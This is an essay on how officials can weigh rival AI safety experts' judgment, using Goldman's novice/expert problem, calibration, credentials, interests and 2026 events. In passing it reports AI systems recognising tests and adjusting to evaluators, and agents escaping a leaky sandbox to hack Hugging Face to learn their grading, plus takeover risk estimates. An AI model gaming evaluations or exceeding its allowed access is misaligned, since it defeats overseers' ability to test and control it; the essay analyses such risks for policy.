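# How policymakers can judge whose technical safety judgment deserves trust

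## The problem of choosing between rival safety experts

Officials who regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rarely have the training to judge whether a system is safe, so they rely on technical advisers, who may work for AI companies, universities or government institutes. These advisers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and about which methods could establish that a system is safe. Their advice rests partly on research judgment, a feel for which methods and results are sound. Researchers cannot fully put this judgment into rules, so outsiders struggle to check it.

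In a hypothetical case, an official must decide whether a company may release a new AI system, and three advisers have studied it. Adviser A says that testing the system's behaviour is enough. It behaved well when researchers gave it thousands of tasks and tried to provoke it into doing harm, so A puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%. Adviser B puts the chance at 5% and says that researchers must also examine the system's internal workings, because good behaviour in a test may not last outside it. Adviser C puts the chance at 40% and says that no current method can show that a system this capable is safe. The official has read all three submissions and cannot tell who is right.

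Real experts hold positions like these. Paul Christiano, for instance, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend), shares B's doubt about behavioural tests. In a November 2026 lecture, covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

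### The novice and the experts

The official faces what Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called the novice/two-expert problem, which is whether a layperson can justifiably believe one supposed expert over another, and on what grounds. The problem is essentially the same with more than two experts. A scientist judging a rival can start from her own opinions about the subject, but a novice has none, or none she trusts enough to use. The question appears as early as Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In the 1980s the philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind.

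Goldman was less gloomy because he saw a parallel with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might help a layperson assess experts in the same way, including their track records. He also distinguished two senses of "expert". An expert in the strong sense has unusually many true beliefs about the main questions of a field, while an expert in the weak sense may only know the evidence and what other researchers make of it. A, B and C cannot all be largely right about the system, even if all three are experts in the weak sense.

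In *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, Josh Marshall, who edits the political news site Talking Points Memo, described facing this problem as a novice. He distrusted some of the people raising the alarm about AI in the autumn of 2026, but conceded that if they were not reliable narrators, he was "not clear who the reliable narrators are". A friend sent him a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US government. Marshall thought its proposals were sensible, but much of the reasoning leading up to them seemed to him to rest on assumptions about existential risk that he did not understand.

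The **target question** is the one the official needs answered, which is whether releasing this system will lead to disaster. Nobody yet knows the answer. A **seed question** comes from the same field, but the assessor already knows the answer or soon will. An example is whether an older, thoroughly studied system had a particular hidden flaw. The official can't score A, B and C on the target question, but can score them on a batch of seed questions.

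**Calibration** is the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. Suppose B makes twenty predictions about AI and gives each a 70% chance. B is well calibrated at that level if about fourteen come true, and overconfident if only nine do. One prediction provides very little evidence of calibration. If the official releases the system and nothing goes wrong, all three advisers can say they had allowed for that, since even C thought it more likely than not.

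**Reliability** is agreement between judges or between repeated measurements, and **validity** is agreement with the truth. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy every morning is reliable but not valid. Likewise, ten reviewers who trained in A's laboratory might all arrive at 0.1% only because they learned to reason alike. Disagreement is more informative, because if 0.1%, 5% and 40% are answers to the same question, at least two of them are badly wrong.

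### Judgment, honesty and values

When C advises against release, the official has to trust C's technical judgment, C's honesty (whether C really believes the 40% figure and would report it even if it were inconvenient), and C's view of how much risk is acceptable. An adviser can deserve trust on one of these and not on the others.

Policymakers need to assess an expert's honesty separately from the expert's technical judgment, as a resignation in September 2026 shows. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, in a post quoted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press and voice their fear in private. If he is right, officials cannot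 rely on experts' public statements to learn their technical judgment. But Coxon's sincerity does not settle whether the fear is well founded. Marcus, who doubts near-term extinction but accepts that AI carries real risks, drew roughly this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He wrote that Coxon, after some three years inside two companies, could testify to what his colleagues think, but that other things he said were speculative or outside his expertise.

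Values are harder to spot because they tend to be embedded in technical statements. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI "to an acceptable level" (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). How large the risk is and whether it is falling are technical questions, but what level is acceptable is a value judgment, over which a researcher has no special authority.

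The decision also depends on how the harm of a disaster compares with the benefit of a successful release, and no technical adviser can say which ratio is correct. Suppose the official thinks a disaster would be 100 times as bad as a successful release would be good. Release is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 1%. The official should approve it on A's estimate and refuse it on B's or C's, so the disagreement between B and C doesn't affect the decision. If the official thinks a disaster would be only ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 10%, and B's estimate also supports release.

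Mercatus Center's *AI Experts Aren't Always Right About AI* compares AI experts to public-health officials during Covid-19. Public-health officials learn to put safety above all else, but policymakers have to weigh it against schooling and the economy. The essay quotes Anthony Fauci, a leading US public-health official during the pandemic, as saying "I'm not an economist". In AI, an adviser trained only in safety may treat any risk as too much, while one who has spent a career building products may hardly notice that tolerating a 0.1% risk is a choice.

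### How far apart the experts stand

Real experts are spread out too, as A and C are. In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research underlies modern AI. Christiano opened by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and are in control, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

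Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, like Hinton, is deeply worried about AI wiping out humanity. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried about this "at all". His reasons are partly technical. At an event in Seoul in October, covered by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued that AI advances gradually in many separate areas, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear. He also argued that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

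The two camps interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they would be graded. Much of the AI safety community saw this as a failure of alignment and a sign of worse to come. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what their operators had asked and that the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed.

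Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, took a middle position. They agreed that OpenAI had neglected known precautions, but denied that those precautions would keep working as agents improve. They would spend additional money on control (restraints that hold even when a system's goals are wrong) before alignment. They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, went further and called alignment only one part of a broad set of defences. On that view, A, B and C all focus too narrowly on the system itself, and the official should ask how well the outside world could absorb a failure.

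Several of the alarmed experts have put numbers on the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his in a post replying to Coxon's, and Maxwell quotes it. Christiano gave several figures within about a week. Some were in the lectures and were reported by Wilkins (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, and one was in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Hinton's figure comes second-hand from If Anyone Builds It's *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to a book that argues the danger is real.

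| Expert | Event | Period and conditions | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Next year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Fastest possible development, no period given | "Something like a coin flip" | Wilkins |
| Christiano | Death, enslavement or collateral damage from misaligned AI | Within a year | "Maybe 20 percent" | Wilkins |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% | Maxwell |
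| Hinton | AI kills all humans | No period given | Above 50% | If Anyone Builds It |
| LeCun | AI kills all humans | No period given | No figure; not worried | Forlini |

Almost no two rows are estimates of the same thing. Christiano's figures range from about 10% to about 50%, but they don't contradict each other because they are for different events and conditions. An official who quoted one of them against Hubinger's would be comparing a takeover with an extinction, and one year with ten. Before asking whom to believe, the official has to get A, B and C to answer the same question, with "disaster" defined and a date specified.

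Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% while rating the risk from existing models as low. These views are consistent because he expects the danger to come from later systems that improve themselves, and says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He might sound like A if asked about today's release, but much more like C if asked about one some years from now. Christiano is already close to C. He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

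These statements are not a representative sample of the field. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, observed that the views of the risk that reached the general public were some of the most extreme, because fear sells. The statements do show that an expert's eminence cannot settle the question, since of the three people who shared one Turing Award, two are alarmed and one is dismissive. *If Anyone Builds It* treats that split as a sign of an immature field, and contrasts it with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists would nearly all have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. The inference seems fair as far as it goes, but an immature field may overrate a danger as easily as underrate it, and the supplement grants that disagreement does not prove the book's thesis.

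### Why a surgeon is easier to choose

People often have to choose between experts whose judgment they cannot check themselves. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still ask how many such operations each surgeon has done and how many of the patients died. The official has no comparable record to consult, because the outcome everyone fears has never happened. Gold (2026) raises this objection to Hubinger's 10% in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, arguing that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, yet a number from a head of alignment science sounds to most people like an expert estimate. This is a good reason to distrust the precision of all such figures, including A's 0.1%, but it is not a reason to think the true risk is small.

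Waiting for results would be of limited help. Suppose the official initially thinks A and B equally likely to be right, releases the system, and nothing happens. A gave that outcome a 99.9% chance and B gave it 95%, so the odds shift to only about 1.05 to 1 in A's favour. If every release carried the same independent risk, it would take 46 releases without a disaster to make A ten times as credible as B. It would take only five to do the same against C, who put the risk of disaster at 40%, if A and C also started out equally credible. A disaster would multiply the odds in B's favour by 50, but by then knowing whom to trust would have lost most of its use.

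The systems will also change over the 46 releases. A surgeon's results from last year are a fair guide to this year's because human anatomy stays the same. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). By the middle of September it had released GPT-6 Astra, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #81*) noted concerns that the new model was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. At one release every two months, the official would wait more than seven years, and A's success with the early models might be a poor guide to how well A would judge the late ones. Maxwell noted that Anthropic's own August safety report still rated the risk that AI doing research on its own would lead to catastrophe as low, but with less confidence than before.

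Another problem is who pays the experts. Surgeons also earn money by operating, but a patient can get a second opinion from one who gains nothing either way. In AI, many of the best-informed people work for the firms whose products are in question, or help govern them. Hubinger works for Anthropic, Christiano sits on an OpenAI board, and LeCun runs his own AI company, AMI Labs. The sums involved are large. Anthropic's stock market launch in November raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

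It is unclear whether financial interests favour reassurance or warnings. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story, while LeCun considers the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Officials cannot always avoid this problem by consulting outsiders, who may lack access to the system. Maxwell reported that Anthropic said around the start of September that it had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security organisations outside the United States. A British official who consulted the UK's AI Security Institute at that point would have been asking people who had not tested the model.

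## Signs a non-expert can read: arguments, credentials, numbers and interests

An official who cannot judge the science can still look for evidence about the scientists. Goldman lists five kinds: the arguments the rival experts give, how many other experts agree with each of them, how qualified third parties rate them (including through degrees and appointments), their interests and biases, and their track records. He thought track records might be the best of the five. Scoring them requires a set of past predictions, so they belong with forecasting, but the official can look for the other four as soon as the submissions from A, B and C arrive.

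### What an outsider can get from the arguments

Much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman called esoteric statements, which only people trained in the field can check. If B writes that a certain pattern in the system's internal activity is a sign of deception, the official cannot tell whether that is true or how much would follow from it. An outsider can check exoteric statements. If A says that researchers gave the system thousands of tasks, the official can ask for the records, count the tasks and find out who chose them.

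Goldman put more hope in watching how the experts respond to each other. Suppose A and B debate in front of the official, and B offers a rebuttal to every piece of A's evidence, but A offers none to B's. The official can't judge whether the rebuttals are sound, but Goldman regarded the pattern as an inconclusive sign that B knows more. He gave much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce those too. B's main objection here is that a system may behave well only because it recognises a test. A might answer by describing a trial in which the system could not have known it was being tested. If A just repeats how many tasks the system passed, the official can see, without knowing any machine learning, that A hasn't answered the objection.

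Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argued that this test fails in long-running disputes because each side knows the other's points and has smooth answers ready. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert who has no gift for debate. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, raised a similar problem. If the official simply counts objections and replies, a quack can score as well as an expert, but counting only the good ones would take an expert. This is a convincing reason not to infer expertise from a good performance. A failure to answer still seems worth noticing, especially in writing, where a slow reply is not a disadvantage, but it can also mislead. Grundmann mentions the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who saw the correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of them,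 and who would have done badly in any contest of arguments.

Signs of dishonesty are easier to use. Grundmann's list, which he takes largely from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, includes misrepresenting opponents, selecting only favourable evidence and avoiding peer review. In *Expert Disagreement*, Sandman (2017) describes a simple test for them. In four decades as a risk-communication consultant, he often asked his clients' experts what their opponents' best arguments were, and what truth there was in the arguments opponents used most. Surprisingly often, the experts thought the questions were unfair, even in a confidential meeting. The official could put the same questions to A, B and C separately, then ask each whether the others had described their position fairly. An adviser who fails gives the official a reason for distrust. Passing proves little because, as Grundmann says, people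 who know nothing about a subject can also be honest about it.

### Credentials and the esteem of colleagues

Credentials screen out people with no training, whom *Misplaced trust in expertise* calls fake experts. It gives the example of Del Bigtree, a television and film producer who became an influential voice on vaccines. But the paper treats "rogue experts", who have real competence but still give systematically unreliable advice on some subject, as perhaps the greater danger. Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine, and Robert Malone, who did pioneering research on the mRNA technology behind some Covid-19 vaccines, both promoted false claims about Covid-19 vaccines. Degrees and prizes also reflect what people could do when they earned them, which may have been decades ago.

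Researchers can measure whether standing among colleagues predicts accuracy. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) describes six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from medicine, epidemiology, ecology, biosecurity and related fields, ranging from relative novices to people with decades of experience. Participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute. They then privately rated how well everyone in the room, themselves included, would do on a set of test questions, from 0 (no expertise) to 10 (high expertise). Each group answered five to ten factual questions from its own field, and the organisers knew the answers from sources such as experimental results awaiting publication. Participants wrote down private estimates, saw the others' answers, usually discussed the differences, and then gave new ones.

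People agreed closely about who the experts were. Correlations between self-ratings and colleagues' ratings ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Colleagues' ratings also rose with years of experience. The last two columns of the table show how well the ratings predicted accuracy. Burgman and colleagues measured accuracy as distance from the true answer, so a negative figure there means the more highly rated people did better.

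| Workshop | People scored | Rating and years of experience | Rating and error, first estimates | Rating and error, final estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.55 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.51 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.59 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.84 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.62 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

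None of the twelve correlations with error was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them. But the groups were small, and nine of the twelve correlations favoured the highly rated participants. Averaged over the six workshops, with larger groups given more weight, the correlation is a little under 0.2 in their favour for both first and final estimates. If that relationship is real, status accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. Status is therefore probably some guide to accuracy, but a much weaker one than the participants assumed.

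Burgman and colleagues also found that the average of a group's final estimates was usually about as good as, or better than, the answers of its best-regarded member. The comparison somewhat favors the group, because it used the group's answers from after discussion and that member's from before.

Factual questions about weeds and frogs are very different from the target question, but the difference does not obviously help A, B and C. Burgman and colleagues noted that experience improves judgment most where people get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do every day. Nobody gets such feedback on predictions of an AI catastrophe.

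Credentials raise a further difficulty in a young field. Goldman pointed out that they rest on agreement, because established experts certify students who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. In AI safety, the advisers disagree about the methods. A doctorate in machine learning shows that A can build and train AI systems, but the advisers also dispute whether that equips anyone to predict how a far more capable system will behave. The official might suspect A of epistemic trespassing, the philosophers' term for passing judgment as an expert outside one's own field. Levy warns that this accusation is itself hard for a novice to assess. His example is William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are causing climate change. Happer looks like a trespasser until one learns that climate science relies heavily on physicists.

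### When more supporters add weight

Suppose forty researchers have signed A's submission and only two have signed B's. Goldman used probability theory to show why the forty signatures might add no evidence beyond A's own judgment.

Evidence changes the odds of a claim by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Let H be the claim that the system has no dangerous hidden flaw, X the fact that A endorses H, and Y the fact that another researcher endorses it too. The ratio for both endorsements together is

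[P(X given H) ÷ P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) ÷ P(Y given X and not-H)]

The left-hand bracket is the factor by which A's endorsement alone changes the odds of H, and the right-hand bracket is the further factor contributed by the supporter. If A would endorse H with probability 0.8 were it true and 0.4 were it false, A's endorsement doubles the odds. If a former student of A's goes along with A 90% of the time, whether A is right or wrong, the right-hand bracket is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the student's support doesn't change the odds. Even if all forty signatories defer to A in this way, the odds only double.

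Goldman called such a supporter a non-discriminating reflector. Even someone who follows A only 40% of the time adds nothing if he is as likely to do so when A is wrong as when A is right. His agreement is evidence for A's claim only if he is more likely to agree when A is right. Suppose A has endorsed H, and a researcher from elsewhere would then agree with probability 0.8 if H is true but only 0.5 if it is false. That researcher's agreement multiplies the odds on H by 1.6, raising them from 2 to 3.2. A second outside researcher, who can catch mistakes that both A and the first missed, might have the same probabilities of agreeing even after both have endorsed H. The second agreement would then raise the odds to about 5, whereas forty signatures from non-discriminating reflectors would have left them at 2.

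To find out which kind they are, the official can ask how each signatory came to agree. Goldman described two good ways. A supporter might have worked independently of A, for instance by running separate experiments on the system, or might have checked A's reasoning for faults that A had not considered and found that none of them mattered. Signatories who only read A's summary and found it persuasive have done neither. Sandman thinks that most expert opinion is second-hand in this way, since experts who have not read the key studies repeat what other experts say the studies concluded. He adds two warning signs that a field has become dogmatic: its members demonise even partial dissenters, and they cite the size of the consensus instead of giving evidence.

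Levy objects that scientists have to depend on one another. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and co-authors often could not repeat each other's work. The healthy amount of deference differs between fields, and he doubts that outsiders can judge it. He is probably right about judging a whole field, but the official only needs to learn whether forty named people tested this system themselves. That depends more on asking them, for instance with a questionnaire, than on technical expertise. A questionnaire would still miss some forms of dependence. Two laboratories that never spoke to each other might both have used the same public set of test tasks, and a gap in it would have misled both.

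Grundmann gives more weight than Goldman does to how many experts agree. He advises laypeople to treat working scientists as experts in a minimal sense, because science selects its members for competence, and then to follow the view that a large majority of them share. This works well for climate change but gives the official little help with A, B and C, since there is no such majority. Grundmann also makes the advice conditional on open competition, diversity of views and independence from outside pressure. The official cannot take these conditions for granted when many of the researchers with the best access work for the companies whose systems are in question. Goldman says that where opinion is more evenly split, the smaller camp may carry more weight if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

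### Does it take an expert to pick an expert?

Taken to its conclusion, this kind of doubt would leave the official with no way to choose. The programmer and investor Paul Graham gave a well-known version, which he called the design paradox, in *Great Hackers* (2004). He argued that American cars are ugly because people with bad taste run the companies that make them. The companies could hire a great designer, but executives without taste cannot recognise one from a portfolio, and prizes and previous jobs depend more on fashion and connections than on ability.

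John Wentworth's essay *What Money Cannot Buy* extended the idea from taste to expertise in general. Its sequel, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), applies the idea to people who can pay for anything. Someone probably knows which orders a president should give to raise economic growth, but the president cannot tell that person from the millions who wrongly claim to know, some of them sincerely. Jeff Bezos would have the same problem if he wanted to spend a billion dollars on a cure for cancer.

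Applied to the official, the argument has five steps:

1. The official cannot work out directly whether the system is safe.
2. To choose between A, B and C, the official must therefore rely on signs of who judges best.
3. Advisers who are mistaken or dishonest can also display the signs that are easy to read, such as fluency, degrees and a list of supporters.
4. Telling when those signs mislead takes knowledge of the field.
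5. The official lacks that knowledge, and so can only choose well by luck.

Levy's article is largely a defence of the fourth step. He goes through Goldman's list and concludes that using each sign properly means settling a question that only insiders can settle. He then compares the novice to a trespasser, arguing that if a virologist's opinions on economics deserve little trust, a layperson's opinion about which virologist has the healthier pattern of citations deserves even less.

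Goldman's answer addresses the third step. Some signs are hard to fake, because a claim that only experts can assess at first may later become one that anybody can check. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell that a repaired car now starts. Graham similarly thinks programmers find out how good their peers are only by working with them. He once thought a friend was "a complete idiot", but later considered him a great programmer. An official might learn a good deal about B by collaborating on smaller questions for two years, although Graham was writing about programmers judging each other.

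An essay on the forum LessWrong, *just hiring people is sometimes still actually possible*, counters that organisations do hire good people in fields their leaders don't understand. The discussion under it mentions that Tesla recruited an impressive computer-security specialist. A sceptical commenter answered that recruitment alone is not enough, because Samsung employs good designers but cannot give them the power to shape the finished product. Similarly, a government could appoint the best of the three advisers and then overrule that adviser on every important decision.

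The fifth step also claims too much. A sign that moves the official from even odds to two to one is useful, even though it leaves a one in three chance of being wrong. Levy makes the good counterargument that if checking degrees or obvious successes could settle a dispute, somebody would have settled it by now. A, B and C are the advisers still in dispute after the easy cases are settled, so the signs should work less well on them than on experts in general. This seems to be the best reason for pessimism, and it gives officials grounds to distrust any sign that strongly favors one adviser but has failed to persuade other careful people.

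Levy does not conclude that trust in experts is groundless. He thinks people use Goldman's signs to extend trust from institutions they already rely on to new people and claims, so the result can only be as good as the starting point. Two ministries might both check credentials carefully and still choose different advisers, A and C, because one began by trusting a national academy of engineering and the other a safety institute. He also grants, in a footnote, that deciding between two answers may take less expertise than producing one, because the judge can start from what the rivals agree on. If all three advisers accept that this system can recognise some tests, the official can treat that as settled and ask A why the results still count.

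His remedy is to improve the signs themselves. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew sellers personally, governments and traders developed substitutes for reputation, such as trade associations and stock exchanges. In AI safety, a modest equivalent would be a rule requiring every submission to state who ran each test, who paid for it and what the company refused to let the testers see.

### Interests and biases

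Goldman thought that experts' interests are among the easiest evidence about them for an outsider to discover. If two experts differ only in that one has a clear bias, the official should trust the other. He cited a 1999 paper in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared published studies of new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may mainly fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Either way, readers learn very little from the absence of unfavourable conclusions in a company-sponsored study, because 95% of such studies have none.

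Bias rarely affects just one side. Suppose A's firm earns fees from the companies whose systems it tests, B's laboratory needs grants to study the internal workings of AI systems, C's institute lives on donations from people who fear extinction, and each adviser recommends what brings in money. Levy observes that climate sceptics and climate scientists accuse each other of being motivated by money, and that many scientists do depend on winning the next grant. He thinks money distorts one side's work more than the other's, but that a novice would find the difference hard to see. Goldman worried more about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers competing for funds may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, so an official who asks someone else in the field for a second opinion will hear the same exaggeration.

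So a list of interests eliminates none of the three. The official can learn more by asking how likely each person would have been to make the same statement if it were false. Suppose the official begins with a 5% chance that the system has a serious hidden flaw. A company employee, whom the official had identified beforehand as well placed to know, then warns that it does. If the employee would have given that warning with probability 0.3 if the flaw existed and 0.03 if it did not, the warning multiplies the odds of a flaw by 10, raising its chance from 5% to about 34%. The company assures everyone that the system is sound, which it would do with probability 0.95 if that were true and 0.90 if it were false. The ratio is only about 1.06, so the assurance by itself lowers the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 4.7%.

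Silence can also be evidence. If the company declined to give its usual assurance, the odds of a flaw would double, because it would decline 10% of the time if there were a flaw and 5% if there were not. If the employee said nothing, the chance of a flaw would drop only to about 3.7%, since most employees keep quiet whether or not there is a flaw.

Courts and historians have long given extra credit to people who say things that harm their own interests, because few people would harm themselves to say something they did not believe. But a sincere speaker can still be mistaken. Suppose an employee would come to believe that a safety flaw exists with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.3 if it were not, and that half of those who believe in it speak up despite the harm to themselves. The probability of a warning is then 0.3 if the flaw is real and 0.15 if it is not, so a warning only doubles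 the odds that the flaw is real. Greater harm to those who speak up would reduce both probabilities, but their ratio would stay at 2, because it depends on how well employees can recognise a flaw.

### The resignation and the dismissals of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 looks like a warning that involved personal sacrifice. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he researched pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct.

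The official should not multiply the odds by 10 on hearing this, because that figure was for an employee chosen in advance, whereas the public hears from whichever employee happens to speak. If a company has 100 staff, and each independently has a 3% chance of giving a warning when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false warning is 95%. News that somebody has resigned in alarm would then be about as informative as the company's own assurance. The number of warnings would be far more informative, because with these figures about thirty people would speak up if the danger were real and about three if it were not.

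Hubinger's reply adds some evidence because he works on alignment and Coxon worked on pretraining, so they probably reached their views by partly different routes. It adds less than a stranger's would, because they shared an employer and no doubt heard many of the same arguments. Hubinger's other judgment, that existing models pose a low risk, may be more useful to the official. Sandman advises anyone who wants to convince sceptics to find an expert who leans the other way, and Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10%, leans heavily towards alarm. His reassurance about today's models therefore counts for more than the same words from A. For the same reason, Kapoor and Narayanan's admission that they had been too confident in companies' precautions counts for more than a similar complaint from C.

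People can also benefit from giving warnings. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon's post drew 104 million views. A researcher who leaves in alarm may gain an audience or a backer for a new institute, and a company may profit if talk of danger makes its product sound powerful. Such rewards make false warnings more likely in general, though they are not evidence about Coxon's own motives. If the probability of a warning were 0.3 when there is danger and 0.03 when there is none, a warning would multiply the odds of danger by ten. If rewards raised the second probability to 0.15, a warning would only double the odds. It would stop being evidence only if the rewards made it equally likely with or without danger.

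The OpenAI dismissals are harder to interpret because the two sides dispute what happened. In early October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) summarised early reports suggesting that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

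The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

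Neither account is strong evidence of whether the company retaliated. A company would deny retaliation even if it had retaliated, and people who have lost their jobs have reputations to defend even if they broke the rules. Unlike Coxon, the three made their accusation after their loss, so losing their jobs doesn't prove they are sincere. The dispute depends on facts that an outsider with access to the documents could check, such as what the policy said, what METR received, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar exchanges before. But even if all of those facts were known, the official could not tell from them which of A, B and C is right about the risk.

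It would matter more for the warnings officials receive in future. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI has talked about their dismissal has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Suppose they are right, and employees become only a fifth as likely to speak up, whether or not there is a flaw. Each warning would still multiply the odds of a flaw by 10, but the official would hear far fewer of them. The silence of the employee in the earlier example would also be much weaker evidence, lowering the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 4.7% instead of 3.7%. This would happen even if OpenAI's version is entirely true, because employees stay quiet based on what they believe about the dismissals. A government that wants to hear from insiders therefore has a reason to protect them before anyone has established who was right.

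## Whether research judgment can be trusted when it cannot be explained

An insider who is free to speak may still be unable to give reasons. Suppose an official asks an insider why one pattern inside a system is worrying and another is harmless. The insider replies that, after years of studying such patterns, the first one just looks wrong. The insider may be honest and even right, but has given the official no reasoning that someone else could check.

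B is relying on **tacit research judgment**, the kind of judgment that researchers cannot fully put into rules. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) defined it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions.

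### Secrets, skills and hunches

This definition includes secrets, which Collins called concealed knowledge and distinguished from the other kinds. A laboratory may keep its tricks to itself, or a journal may have no room for them. If B's employer forbids B to describe a method, the official can offer confidentiality or insist on disclosure. The other kinds remain a problem even when everyone is trying to help. A scientist may not realise which of a hundred details a colleague needs to hear, or may do something important out of habit without noticing it.

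Patient questioning can bring out some of this knowledge. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, calls knowledge "relational" if people could describe it if somebody made the effort, unlike bodily skills such as balancing on a bicycle. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and worked out which signs they were using. Some of the signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The official could similarly ask B to go through the last five patterns that looked wrong and explain what B later found out about each.

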